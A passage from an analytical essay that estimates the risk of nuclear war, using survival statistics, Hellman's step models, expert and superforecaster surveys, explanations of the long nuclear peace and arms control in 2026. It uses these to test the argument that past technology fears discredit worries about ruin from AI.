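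Other statements in Mueller's collection are closer to warnings. Albert Einstein wrote in 1950 that humanity was doomed unless it could soon abolish the mutual fear of attack, but he gave no date. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote in 1961 that unless people thought more seriously and soberly, the world would not reach 2000, and perhaps not even 1965, without a cataclysm. Kahn could reply that people did so, and the condition is too vague to check, so the forecast's apparent failure tells us very little.

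The same collection also includes mistaken predictions of peace. In 1913 the American scientist David Starr Jordan said that the great European war would never come, and in 1914 the journalist Henry Noel Brailsford expected no more wars among the six great powers. A list of bad predictions leaves out people who thought nuclear war was possible but unlikely, because their statements are rarely striking enough to quote.

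### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Mueller (2018) concludes from the long series of nuclear disasters that never happened that "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." It is also possible that the risk was serious and people were moderately lucky.

By the survival formula for repeated risks, (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of no nuclear war in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 is (1 − *p*)^81, where *p* is the annual risk. Suppose somebody has no idea whether the annual risk is 0.1, 1 or 5 percent, and so gives each figure a weight of one third. To take account of the record, this person multiplies each weight by the chance of 81 years without nuclear war at that level of risk, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

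| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of war in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 67% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 33% | 32% | 63% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 33% | 1% | 99% |

Eighty-one years without nuclear war nearly rule out the 5 percent hypothesis but barely change the probability of the 1 percent one. At a 1 percent annual risk, the world would avoid nuclear war for that long almost half the time, so the record would not require extraordinary luck. Yet the same annual risk implies a 63 percent chance of nuclear war in any given century. Averaged over the three hypotheses with their new weights, the annual risk falls from about 2 percent to about 0.4 percent, and the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years is about 28 percent.

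These results depend heavily on the starting weights. The record only about doubles the odds of the 0.1 percent hypothesis relative to the 1 percent one, so a person who began with a strong preference between them will still have it. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, an event that has not happened in *n* trials very likely has a probability below 3/*n* per trial. For 81 years, that gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent a year, which is above nearly every figure that anyone now defends.

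Forecasters also disagree about which past events to count. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, some participants estimating nuclear risk took the past frequency of nuclear catastrophe to be zero. Others counted the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some excluded these attacks because they happened during a world war. One team noted that these choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

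The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which it surely was not. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman writes that the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, although it made up about 0.13 percent of the time. A record of years without nuclear war limits only the total risk over the whole period. That risk could have been concentrated in a few very dangerous weeks between long safe stretches, so we can't tell from the record whether this year is safer than average.

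As with lists of past fears, only survivors can consult this record, so they may underestimate a risk that would have killed them. If a thousand planets each had a 5 percent annual risk of a war that killed everyone on the planet, about 16 would still have inhabitants after 81 years. Those inhabitants would all look back on 81 years without such a war and might conclude that their risk had been low. This bias matters less for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.

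### Multiplying the steps to war

A long record without disaster can still provide useful evidence about the risk if some of the steps towards disaster have occurred. Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash a tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought down the aircraft. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a tank. An analyst could have estimated the chance of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft and seen that the Concorde was much more dangerous than its record suggested.

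Hellman applied this method to nuclear war in 2008. In a later account, Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divides the path to war into four steps:

1. An event occurs that could start a major crisis involving Cuba.
2. The event does produce a major crisis.
3. Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis.
4. That use leads to full-scale war.

He put the rate of the first step at 6 percent a year, or three events in fifty years, and the chance of the second at one in three. Their product is 2 percent a year, or one major crisis every fifty years. For the third step he had only a range, which his later chapter gives as 1 to 50 percent. Multiplying 2 percent by that range puts the annual chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use between 0.02 and 1 percent. If, for illustration, half of such uses grew into full-scale war, the annual risk of full-scale war would be between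 0.01 and 0.5 percent.

The model multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The third input adds the most uncertainty because people know so little about it. Hellman's range for it covers a factor of fifty, whereas his count of initiating events would be off by a factor of three only if he had miscounted badly. The model also leaves out every route to war that does not involve Cuba, so Hellman regards its result as a lower bound on the total risk.

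The men who managed the crisis of 1962 also disagreed about the third input, though they had sat in the same meetings. Hellman reports that C. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, and that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at one in 100. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, but he may not have meant nuclear war. If a crisis this severe happens once in 66 years, the length of the period Hellman considers, Bundy's figure implies an annual risk of about 0.015 percent and Kennedy's implies 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

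Hellman's own best estimate is about 1 percent a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He reaches it by elimination. Ten percent is too high, because the world would then have had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because the world could then probably continue as it is for about a thousand years. At the past rate, those years would bring 15 major crises, and he considers it likely that at least one would end in nuclear war.

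The upper limit is convincing, but the lower one depends on the same disputed number as before. On Bundy's odds, 15 crises would carry a combined chance of nuclear war of only 14 percent. Some of Hellman's other inputs are even weaker. He suggests there was around a 25 percent chance that the submarine B-59 would use its nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to, even though three officers had to agree.

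Estimates can also depend heavily on how often crises occur. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing every year. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk rises from about 1 percent a year to about 17 percent. Even at 17 percent a year, the world would have had a 58 percent chance of getting through three years of the war without a nuclear war, so the fact that it did is only weak evidence that Hellman's estimate was too high.

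In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a similar model for false alarms between the United States and Russia. They treated false alarms as random events with an average rate, and used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to war. The main inputs are the chance of a crisis, the rate of false alarms, and the chance that leaders respond to a false alarm by attacking.

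An example with invented numbers shows how these inputs interact. Suppose that a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, that the two countries are in a severe crisis 2 percent of the time, and that leaders who receive a false alarm in such a crisis launch their missiles one time in ten. The annual risk from alarms during crises is then 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 5,000. But false alarms may be more common during crises, when forces are on high alert. If they were five times as common, the risk would be one in 1,000. Researchers can look for the rate of alarms in military records, but they have almost no evidence of how leaders would respond to a convincing warning during a severe crisis.

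This is why Baum and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, did not give an estimate in 2018. They described 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin, but thought that assigning probabilities to them would take too much guesswork. They also searched for earlier attempts to model or quantify the risk and found only a handful from seven decades. Hellman defends rough figures by arguing that even an error of a factor of ten can be tolerable. A risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable and a risk of 1 percent would not, so a rough estimate is useful if it can distinguish between them. That seems right, though the models are probably more useful for showing which steps deserve attention than for estimating the total risk.

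### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask experts for estimates. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists in security and nuclear proliferation estimated the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20 percent. No attack occurred in that time, which gives some reason to prefer the judgment of people who said 5 percent. It does not refute the specialists, because an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

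The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts in various fields and 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. They made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers over several months. The table gives the median final forecasts of the superforecasters and the nuclear experts, along with those of college graduates in a separate survey.

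| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% |
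| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 2% |

These forecasters gave very different probabilities for any nuclear use, mass death and extinction. The superforecasters thought a deadly use by 2030 was eight times as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity, and 4,000 times as likely as extinction. The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about worse outcomes. They nearly agreed about use, but for 2100 the experts' forecast was twice the superforecasters' for mass death and about seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. However, only 13 experts answered the questions on mass death and extinction, and only four answered the question on use.

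Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views on the threats they debated.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey of 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent among the public. Spread over about 21 years, the experts' figure is roughly 0.25 percent a year and the superforecasters' roughly 0.05 percent. Hellman's estimate for a major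 nuclear war is four times the experts' annual figure and twenty times the superforecasters'.

The experts' estimates varied widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 percent or more. Those who gave high figures pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low figures pointed to the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and the strength of deterrence, and some doubted that any war would involve enough attacks on large cities to kill ten million people.

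Williams and colleagues also asked what would change these forecasts. The median expert saw a 5 percent chance of serious fighting between Russia and the United States by 2030, and would roughly triple the forecast of catastrophe if it happened. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would more than double the forecast. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack before 2030 by leaders who wrongly believed they were under attack at 1.3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1 percent. An accidental explosion would not change the median forecast of either group, and some respondents would lower theirs because they expected the shock to make governments more careful. The experts thought that six feasible policies, including a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk. If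 they are right, the constant *p* in the calculations above depends partly on which policies governments choose.

The superforecasters' record is only a limited reason to prefer their estimates, because it comes mostly from questions that resolved within one to six months. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of such skill over decades. Short-term questions about rare events also can't quickly show which forecasters are better. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.5 percent chance, and the nuclear experts 2 percent, that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. None did, and both answers look equally reasonable. The experts may be biased, since people who expect nuclear war are probably more inclined to make a career of preventing it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study that also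 compares skilled forecasters with specialists, treats the amount of disagreement as some indication of how uncertain the forecasts are, and by that standard they are very uncertain.

### From the risk of war to the risk of ruin

The annual figures above are estimates of the risk of nuclear war, not of ruin, since civilization might recover from even a very large nuclear war. The annual risk of ruin is the annual risk of war multiplied by the chance that a war would be ruinous.

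| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance that the war is ruinous | Annual risk of ruin | Risk of ruin over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

A 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war means a 63 percent chance of at least one war in a century. If one such war in a hundred would ruin civilization, the chance of ruin over the same century is about 1 percent. Using the 63 percent figure as the chance of ruin would then overstate it by a factor of more than sixty.

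The tournament gives a rough idea of what forecasters would put in the second column. The ratio of their median forecast of extinction by 2100 to their median forecast of mass death implies that a nuclear catastrophe on that scale would have about a 2 percent chance of causing extinction for the superforecasters, and about 7 percent for the nuclear experts. The chance of ruin should be higher, because ruin also includes permanent collapse. It should be lower if the first column counts small nuclear wars, which are the most likely kind and would almost never be ruinous. Both columns have to refer to the same kind of war, which is easy to get wrong when the figures come from different sources.

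Earlier estimates of the risk over roughly a century also vary widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 1 percent. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is close to what ruin means here, at 0.1 percent. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.005 percent for a similar outcome. The highest is 200 times the lowest. The years without nuclear war do little to narrow that range, because they are evidence only about how often nuclear wars happen. Estimates of how often such a war would be ruinous depend on the disputed research into soot and famine, and on guesses about whether the survivors could rebuild.

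## Explanations for why no nuclear war has happened

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war would be more reassuring if people knew why there hasn't been one. A stable cause may continue to prevent war, but the past is a poor guide if the peace was largely due to chance. Scholars have proposed five main explanations: deterrence, a moral norm against using the weapons, a lack of reasons for the great powers to fight, luck, and deliberate efforts to reduce the risk. These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the record.

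### Deterrence

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons made war between the great powers pointless. Once a state can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, nobody can win a nuclear war against it, and having more warheads than it does brings little advantage. Waltz added that deterrence works on leaders even if they don't believe this theory. D'Ambruoso takes up this point in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, a defence of Jervis.

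The best evidence is D'Ambruoso's observation that as a crisis gets worse, leaders look harder for a way out, even an embarrassing one. Khrushchev tightened his control over nuclear weapons as the Cuban crisis grew, and in 2002 India did not cross the line that divides Kashmir because it believed Pakistan might use the bomb. Nuclear-armed states that do fight each other tend to keep the fighting small. In May 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

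That conflict is also evidence against deterrence, since Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not stop India from bombing Pakistani bases. Nuclear weapons also did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973, or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Deterrence seems to protect a state's survival much better than its outlying interests.

Other critics, whom d'Ambruoso summarises, doubt that nuclear deterrence is as stable as Jervis thought. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press point out that the United States planned to win a nuclear war by destroying Soviet weapons, which gave the Soviet Union reason to build more. Vipin Narang argues that weaker states such as Pakistan have an incentive to use nuclear weapons early in a war and to authorise officers in advance to fire them. D'Ambruoso replies that nuclear peace has survived all these hard cases, and that crises have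 never spun out of control because everyone fears that they will. But a fearful leader does not control everything that happens in a crisis. Khrushchev could not restrain Captain Savitsky, who was out of contact with Moscow aboard the submarine B-59. Deterrence works by influencing decisions to attack, so it gives much less protection against a war that begins with a mistake.

### A moral norm against use

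Deterrence also cannot explain why nuclear states have not used their weapons against enemies who could not retaliate. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against using these weapons developed after 1945 and made leaders see them as unacceptable. Some of her best evidence comes from people who resented the norm. The minutes of a March 1953 White House meeting record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

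Leaders usually had practical reasons for restraint as well, which makes the norm's effect hard to isolate. Few targets in Vietnam suited a nuclear weapon, and using one might have brought China or the Soviet Union into the war. The norm may also be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. A clear majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

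D'Ambruoso calls deterrence and the norm against nuclear use a "double proof", because one could hold if the other failed. That is right for most situations, but the two could fail together. A ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed within days has little to lose from retaliation, and may also have few scruples left about using nuclear weapons.

### Little reason to fight

Mueller, who collected failed predictions of nuclear war, argued in a 1988 article that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace. He thought the victors of the Second World War were broadly content with what they had, and that Soviet leaders hoped to see communism spread through revolutions and had no wish to conquer Western Europe in another enormous war. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and a major conventional war to a jump from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening,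 but anyone reasonably satisfied with life will avoid both.

Mueller argues that countries had little wish to fight another major war, with or without nuclear weapons. Rich countries, including many without nuclear weapons, have largely stopped fighting one another, which supports his view. But Europeans had terrible memories of the First World War too, and these did not prevent the Second. Mueller attributes that war largely to Hitler, which considerably weakens his explanation, because it means one determined leader can overcome everyone else's reluctance. The Cuban missile crisis also fits his explanation poorly, since two countries that had little wish to fight came close to doing so over the missiles themselves. If Mueller is right, deliberate nuclear war was always less likely than people feared, but that does not settle how likely an unintended one was.

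### Luck

Benoît Pelopidas, who worked on the Chatham House study of close calls, thinks scholars give deterrence too much credit and luck too little. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", and that a shared belief in deterrence is not the only plausible reason why there has been no nuclear war. Luck here means the outcome depended on something nobody controlled, such as the signals officer who may have blocked the stairway on B-59, or the one switch that stayed in the safe position at Goldsboro.

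One can judge how much luck mattered by asking what would have happened if the accidental detail had been different. At Goldsboro, a different switch position would probably have led to a nuclear explosion, so luck mattered a great deal. If the stairway on B-59 had been clear, two other officers could still have refused, so luck was only one of several things preventing a launch.

Luck is an incomplete explanation for the whole period without an estimate of how large the risk was. At Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year, ordinary luck would be enough. Luck has to be the main explanation only if the risk was several percent a year.

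### What governments did to reduce the risk

Governments also took many measures to make war less likely or less destructive, and these addressed quite different dangers.

During the Cuban crisis, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. President Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain to Soviet leaders why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. Lewis and colleagues warn that the hotline gives an illusion of safety, since adversaries who distrust each other will still rely on fallible warning systems. It can help in a crisis that lasts for days, but it would have been little use to Brzezinski during the false alarm of 1980, when he had only a few minutes.

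The 1963 test-ban treaty moved nuclear tests underground, which reduced radioactive fallout in the air but did little to slow weapons development.

One possible explanation is that nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than Kennedy feared. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty only partly explains the slower spread, because American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

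**Unauthorised use.** In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces held with only a few American guards present. Such a lock on the nuclear torpedo aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 would have kept the decision to fire it in Moscow. But the American navy long resisted such locks on its missile submarines, because a crew that could not receive the code could not retaliate.

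**Short warning.** American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union in around ten minutes, and Soviet SS-20 missiles posed a similar threat to Western Europe. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them while each other's inspectors watched. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. SIPRI reports that Russia is now building a base in Belarus for the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Russia has fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine with conventional warheads.

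Arms reductions limit the damage a nuclear war could do. NTI credits a series of treaties with helping to shrink the world's arsenals since the mid-1980s, but some of the largest cuts needed no treaty. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and the United States took its bombers off alert. The 150 Tg soot estimate is based on 4,400 warheads being used on cities. All nine nuclear states together had about 4,012 warheads deployed in January 2026, though they could bring thousands more out of storage.

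Nearly all these risk-reduction measures came after October 1962, so they cannot explain why the world survived the Cuban crisis or the 17 years before it. The biggest cuts came when the Cold War was ending, and better relations probably led to the treaties more than the reverse. It is easier to argue that the measures reduced the particular dangers they addressed than that they explain the peace as a whole.

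### Whether fear moved leaders

Fear seems to have contributed to several of these measures. D'Ambruoso argues that frightening crises teach adversaries to cooperate, and cites the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis and Reagan's new interest in talks after Able Archer. Public fear mattered too. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, campaigners drew attention to strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that was turning up in milk and children's teeth. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave much of the credit for moving the president towards the test ban to campaigners, including Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling.

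The protests of the early 1980s had a less direct effect. Around a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear arsenals, and huge crowds in Western Europe opposed the new American missiles. The protests did not stop the missiles, which began to arrive in late 1983. But European opposition was one reason Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles, and the INF Treaty eventually banned them. Reagan's supporters argue that the Soviet Union agreed only because NATO went ahead with the deployment. Both accounts could be true, since the protests may have shaped the offer and the deployment may have persuaded Moscow to accept it.

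Reagan and Gorbachev also spoke about nuclear winter. In a February 1985 interview with the New York Times, Reagan said reputable scientists were warning that "we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He compared the effect to a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that brought snow in July. Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

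These statements show that the research reached Reagan and Gorbachev, the two leaders best able to act on it, but not that it changed their decisions. Reagan had already disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he raised nuclear winter while defending his plan for missile defences. Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards, and a failing economy and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had also pushed him towards arms cuts. Nuclear winter was probably one influence among several. Even if it was decisive, that would not be evidence that the soot estimates were correct, because an exaggerated warning can frighten a leader as much as an accurate one.

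### Warnings that help prevent what they warn of

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. If engineers warn that a bridge is weak and the city repairs it, the bridge stands, just as it would have if the engineers had been wrong. When critics of AI risk list failed fears, they mix warnings that were wrong with warnings that people heeded. But anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so that claim needs its own evidence.

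Four kinds of evidence would help:

1. The danger showed up in measurements or documents that do not depend on how things turned out.
2. People changed what they did, at least partly because of the warning.
3. The change reduced something measurable on the path to the harm.
4. Where people did not take the precaution, the danger continued.

The 1963 test ban does well on all four if the warning is about fallout. Scientists had measured strontium-90 in food and bones, and campaigners and Kennedy's own adviser linked the treaty to the public alarm. According to the United Nations committee on radiation, the average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts a year and has since fallen to about 0.005. France and China did not sign, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The strongest evidence that the treaty made a difference is that the United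 States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. They still wanted to test, and an earlier informal pause had collapsed in 1961, so without the treaty many of those tests would probably have taken place in the open air. The warning succeeded, although the danger to any one person was modest, since even the peak dose was only about a twentieth of what people receive each year from natural sources.

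The same treaty is weak evidence that fear prevented a nuclear war. No one can measure how close a war is, or compare our world with one that lacked the treaty. Researchers can only look at intermediate factors, such as how long a message takes to arrive or how many missiles can strike within ten minutes. On that evidence, several warnings about nuclear weapons led to reductions in danger, but nobody can show that the warnings are the reason there was no war.

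### What the precautions cost

The precautions cost little compared with the weapons. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study from the Brookings Institution, estimated that the United States had spent about $5.5 trillion on its nuclear arsenal since 1940. The spending continues, and Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81 percent more than first planned.

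The strategic drawbacks of arms control treaties are more debatable. The INF Treaty prevented the United States and Russia from deploying a class of missile that China, which never signed, built in large numbers. Williams makes a similar complaint about New START in *Three Truths About the End of New START*, written for CSIS. While that treaty was in force, the American land-based missile force shrank by 11 percent and China's grew by 88 percent. But China started from a much smaller force and was not a party to the treaty, so its growth does not show that the limits on Russia failed. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes an American government finding, made "with high confidence", that Russia did not exceed those limits on a large scale.

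Fear of the bomb may also have made people more afraid of nuclear power and led some countries to burn more coal. This could be the greatest harm, since coal smoke kills many people every year. It is hard to measure because accidents at power stations and rising construction costs also turned people against reactors. Any such harm came from the fear, not from the hotline or the locks.

Caution did not stop the nuclear powers from designing, testing and deploying weapons under almost every agreement they signed, or other countries from building hundreds of reactors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments limited and managed the weapons but never came close to giving them up.

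### Nuclear arms in late 2026

Much of this system of limits is now weakening. The world's total number of warheads is still falling slightly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, 20 more than a year earlier, and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, its arsenal will be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States' current stockpile. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has.

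New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Before it expired, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump refused, calling the treaty a "badly negotiated deal", and asked for a better one (Breaking Defense, 2026). Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that the two countries, with no such limits for the first time since 1972, could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

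The early changes have been smaller than that. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days of the treaty's expiry that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the American land-based force could grow from 400 warheads to at most 800, but this would take a great deal of time, money and labour. The two governments have also stopped declaring the figures required by the treaty, which Kristensen and Korda used to draw on. Without this information, each side may plan for the worst about what the other is doing.

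Diplomacy has not yet replaced the treaty. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that dates from Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Atwood and Winkie, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026), report that the Trump administration is pressing for a more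 practical step, in which American and Chinese officials would visit each other's nuclear sites.

The pause in nuclear testing has held so far. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has 188 signatures but is not in force, because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. In late 2025 Trump ordered officials to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), nobody could tell whether this meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The United States has since accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026). China and Russia deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). An underground blast in Nevada on 30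 September 2026 used only chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, said the blast would help detect other countries' small tests.

On 27 January 2026, shortly before New START expired, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than it had ever been (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The statement cites fighting in 2025 that involved Russia, India and Pakistan, and Israel and the United States. It also cites a growing arms race, the lack of talks, climate change, biology and AI. The clock's setting is the judgment of a board of experts, not a measurement. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban crisis, so a setting of 85 seconds does not mean that 2026 is more dangerous than October 1962.

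Nuclear arsenals are far smaller than they were in 1986, which limits the worst that could happen but does not show that war has become unlikely. If deterrence or the norm against using nuclear weapons has kept the peace, it is reasonable to expect that peace to continue, though more nuclear rivalries will test it. Mueller's explanation depends on major powers being satisfied with their position, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes that harder to assume. If agreements and inspections helped prevent war, the annual risk has probably risen since they began to lapse. If luck played a large part, the danger was always greater than it seemed during the quiet years.

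## Whether the nuclear case answers the objection

The nuclear case is a good reply to the historical form of the "proves too much" objection, which depends on the record of past fears, but a much weaker reply to the logical form, which depends on what ruin-based precaution would forbid.

### The historical form as an argument

The historical form has four steps:

1. People have often feared that a technology would bring ruin.
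2. None of those fears was justified.
3. If no past fear of this kind was justified, the next one will not be either.
4. So the fear that AI will bring ruin is not justified.

A fear can be justified without coming true, so the nuclear case contradicts step 2 even though, as critics point out, civilization is still here. Warning systems reported attacks that were not happening, a single switch prevented a four-megaton explosion in North Carolina, and a war that burned enough cities could starve billions of people. Nobody knows whether civilization would recover from such a war, so the evidence justifies believing that ruin was a real possibility, but not that it was likely.

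One justified fear refutes the claim that such fears are always groundless, but not the claim that they usually are. A critic can rewrite step 2 to say that hardly any of the fears were justified, and conclude that the fear of AI is probably not justified either.

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, gives a rough idea of how much one case matters. If *k* of *n* past fears were justified, the rule estimates the chance that the next one is justified as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ben Landau-Taylor's list in Palladium has five fears besides AI. If none of them was justified, the formula gives 1/7, or 14 percent. If only the fear of nuclear war was justified, the estimate doubles to 2/7, or 29 percent, which still means the next fear is probably not justified. Five hand-picked cases are far too few for a forecast, though, and one of them, global warming, is still under way.

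The argument for precaution against ruin requires only a real chance of ruin, so an answer of "probably not" does not defeat it. But a danger can justify fear and still be unlikely to ruin civilization. If a danger like nuclear war carries a 1 percent chance of ruin over a century, a 29 percent chance of facing another such danger adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of ruin.

The "usually" version is more useful for estimating what a society loses by acting on false alarms. If four fears in five are groundless, a society that bans whatever it fears gives up four useful technologies for every dangerous one it avoids.

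### Nuclear war as a failed prophecy

Landau-Taylor would not accept even the one exception. He argues that people kept fearing nuclear ruin but changed their reasons. At first they thought the explosions alone would end civilization. After 1950 they feared the "cobalt bombs" that the physicist Leo Szilard had described, which would spread long-lasting radiation. Nobody built one, and weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. In the 1980s people began to fear nuclear winter instead. Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern in the move from fear of pollution to fear of global warming.

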